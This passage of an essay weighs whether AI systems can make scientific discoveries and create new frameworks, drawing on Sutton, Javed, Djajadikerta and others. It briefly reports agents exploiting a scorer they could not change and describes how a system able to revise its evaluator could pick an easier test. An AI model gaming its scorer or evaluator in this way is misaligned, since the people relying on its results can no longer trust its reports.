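Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student Javed. He says language models are both a good and a bad example of his "bitter lesson", because they made excellent use of computing power at first but will eventually be limited by human text. He also rejects artificial training data, because any simulator that people write is tiny compared with the world. Javed asks who would produce the data if all the AI companies' engineers went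 on vacation.

That is a fair worry about training environments that people have to design. It matters less in AI research, where training a small network is a real experiment, though the results may not hold for large networks.

Sutton's claim would be hard to defend if a purely imitative model regularly produced new and true results without anyone selecting among its outputs. In practice, people nearly always select, even if only by publicising the best answers. A fair test would have to specify in advance which outputs count.

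### When the problem is badly posed

A system that tries things and evaluates them can still be working on the wrong problem. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes an ordinary task as five components, Q = (P, R, G, T, V), which people usually fix before the model starts. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (Djajadikerta) makes a similar argument using a historical case that fits this scheme well. In 1849 William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that low-lying districts had the most. Like other doctors of the time, he believed that bad air caused the disease, and he thought this air collected in low places.

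| Component | In Farr's case |
|---|---|
| P, the problem | Predict which districts cholera will hit hardest |
| R, the representation | Each district's height and air quality |
| G, the objective | Get as close as possible to the real number of deaths |
| T, the tools | Death records and statistics |
| V, the evaluator | A count of deaths in the next outbreak |

A machine-learning system could have found subtler patterns in Farr's records and made useful predictions. But low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames, and people got ill from the water. R doesn't include water, so no search within R could have produced the right explanation. V might not have exposed the mistake, because the predictions could have been good anyway.

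More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped either. Each observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If bad air and bad water predict the same deaths in every district on record, that ratio is always 1, and a million records leave the odds unchanged. Suppose someone then finds a low-lying district with clean water, where the probability of an outbreak is 80% if bad air is the cause and 10% if bad water is. If no outbreak occurs, the odds in favour of water rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

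An agent working within a task can still discover that something is wrong, even if it can't tell what. If districts at the same height had very different death rates, the remaining error would suggest a missing variable, and an agent with access to other records could look for it. John Snow did something similar in the 1850s when he compared the customers of rival water companies, decades before Robert Koch identified the bacterium.

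Yang and colleagues think that developers can train models in the skills they lack: choosing an unknown worth studying, reframing a question, changing the variables, and working out which assumption a failed experiment has refuted. They blame training and evaluation that reward only the work done after people have set up the task. This is a fault in the objective, so their paper supports the argument from untried training.

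Under their proposal, a system that can revise its evaluator can make its work look better by choosing an easier test. Anthropic's agents found ways to exploit a scorer even when they couldn't change it. Yang and colleagues therefore insist on outside evidence that the model can't rewrite, such as laboratory measurements. Their main example is GALILEO, a drug-discovery system that tests peptides (short chains of amino acids) with robots and hands-on experiments. The results changed its later targets, experiments and designs, and after five rounds it had a reusable design rule. But Yang and colleagues count any people involved as part of the system, so the example doesn't show that a model did the rethinking.

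Researchers could test this ability by giving models a mix of sound tasks and tasks with a planted flaw, such as a missing variable or leaked test answers. They would also have to count false alarms, because a model can question its task without good grounds, as the TabPFN agent did when it declared that no internal signal could work.

### Learning that stops

Sutton's other objection, which Gwern shares, is that a model's parameters stay fixed during use. Sutton finds it strange to expect PhD-level expertise from something that no longer learns. This objection would apply even to a model with a perfect reward and a well-posed problem. A research programme seems to need continued learning, because each experiment changes which questions are worth asking next.

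Javed adds that people who shift a paradigm build new abstractions from their own experience and then plan with them, which he thinks current systems can't do at all. Sutton thinks AI does well at Go and mathematics because the rules are known in advance, so a system can plan without first learning how its world works. In the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel gives the strongest form of Sutton's case, which is that companies will need a new architecture for learning on the job however much they scale their models.

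If so, the training claim is false as it stands, because a model trained for discovery would still stop learning when its training ended. But Sutton's remedy mainly changes the learning procedure. Updating an ordinary model on a single new example can damage much of what it already knew. Sutton calls this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable". He would give each parameter its own step size, learned during training, so that most parameters hardly move when a new example arrives. His continual backprop algorithm also keeps adding units with random parameters, because ordinary training uses up the variety a network starts with.

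Javed doubts that developers could apply these methods to an existing model, and expects they will need to train a new one from scratch. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, that plans to build such systems over the next few years.

The usual reply is that a model can learn during a project by reading its own notes. Javed agrees that notes help but thinks the parameters have to change too. The TriMul experiment gives some idea of how much each contributes. Building on earlier solutions without any training cut the best program's running time by 61%. Also updating the parameters with the objective that favours the best attempts cut it by a further 42%.

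Both kinds of learning helped, though the experiment covered a single problem with an exact score and lasted 50 rounds rather than years. Still, it shows that nothing in the architecture stops developers from updating a model while it works. Javed himself mentions that the company Cursor updates its coding models with data from many users. Learning from one researcher's experience is harder because there is much less data.

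A laboratory could test the objection by giving two copies of a model the same long series of related projects and the same amount of computing. The first would keep only written notes, while the second would also update its parameters. If the first stopped improving while the second kept improving, Sutton and Javed would be right that notes aren't enough.

### What would reward a new framework?

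A model that kept learning might still only get better at the existing way of doing science. Djajadikerta fears "hypernormal science", in which AI makes ever better predictions within current theories while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions. For example, an AI trained on breeders' records could learn to predict the size and colour of an animal's offspring but would never discover the gene.

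He also describes a model that learned to predict orbits from ten million simulated solar systems but acquired no representation of gravity. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports a similar pattern in tests of several predictive systems. The systems formed a realistic model of the simplest examples, but this ability faded quickly as the examples became more complex. These results show that good prediction doesn't guarantee understanding, but they leave open whether a model could find the law if its training rewarded that.

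Djajadikerta also cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. The narrowing may reflect which problems scientists choose more than what AI can do, since AI is most useful where there are already plenty of data.

His most serious point is that nobody knows how to score a new framework when it first appears. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether, the supposed carrier of light, and his theory initially explained the experiments about as well as Einstein's special relativity did. A reward based on those experiments would have given both theories similar scores. A reward for simplicity would have favoured Einstein's, but it would also have favoured J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, which was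 simple and wrong.

Software can already search for simple theories. AI Feynman, which looks for the simplest equation that fits the data, found all 100 equations in a test set. Earlier software found 71. But people had chosen the variables and already knew the equations.

Djajadikerta thinks developers could design AI for this purpose if they understood what makes one framework better than another. To find out, he suggests experimenting with groups of AI agents under different research conditions. His objection is therefore about how hard it is to say what developers should reward, and it is compatible with the idea that training could help.

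A developer could train a model in simulated worlds with invented laws, hiding a variable from it and rewarding it for successful predictions in situations unlike those in its data. To predict well, the model might have to introduce the hidden variable on its own. Success in many such worlds would be evidence against Djajadikerta's view, though Sutton would reply that any simulated world is too small.

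### Did any result of 2026 need a new framework?

Franceschelli and Musolesi use Margaret Boden's three types of creativity in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an existing set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules. A hard search can involve combination or exploration, but creating a new framework requires transformation.

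Franceschelli and Musolesi judge that AI agents have not yet reached transformational creativity by this standard. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions and proposing a general rule. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. They regard this as extrapolation from what was already there.

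The mathematical results of 2026 seem to belong in the same category. People had already stated the Jacobian conjecture and Green's problems in existing terms, so it was clear beforehand what would count as an answer. AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's agents improved scores that people had defined. The model in Farmer's example connected two existing structures, and GALILEO's rule is a way to design peptides within existing biology. Some of these searches were very hard, but none seems to have required a new framework. The boundary may be less clear in mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four routes to new mathematical content and leaves open whether each is a kind of abduction.

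The lack of new frameworks from models is weak evidence that they can't produce them, because people rarely do either. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100,000 research results by people introduces a new framework. If models matched that rate and produced 1,000 results in a year, the chance of seeing no new framework would still be 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. People also chose most of the questions, which gave the models little opportunity to introduce a new framework.

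Recognising a new framework might also take years, as it did with special relativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone can test for transformational creativity systematically, since designing the test would require a good deal of that creativity. Mossel, in *The Refutability Gap*, adds that outsiders can't verify whether a model's finding is new, because they can't search its training data. A model could get credit for a framework that came from an obscure paper in that data.

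Agents are also much closer to a competent researcher than a competent researcher is to Einstein. Most good researchers never introduce a new framework. The agents in the shadow evaluations needed no new concepts to avoid their main mistakes, such as refusing to start again. Even grokking first appeared as a late rise in an accuracy score that Burda and Edwards were already measuring.
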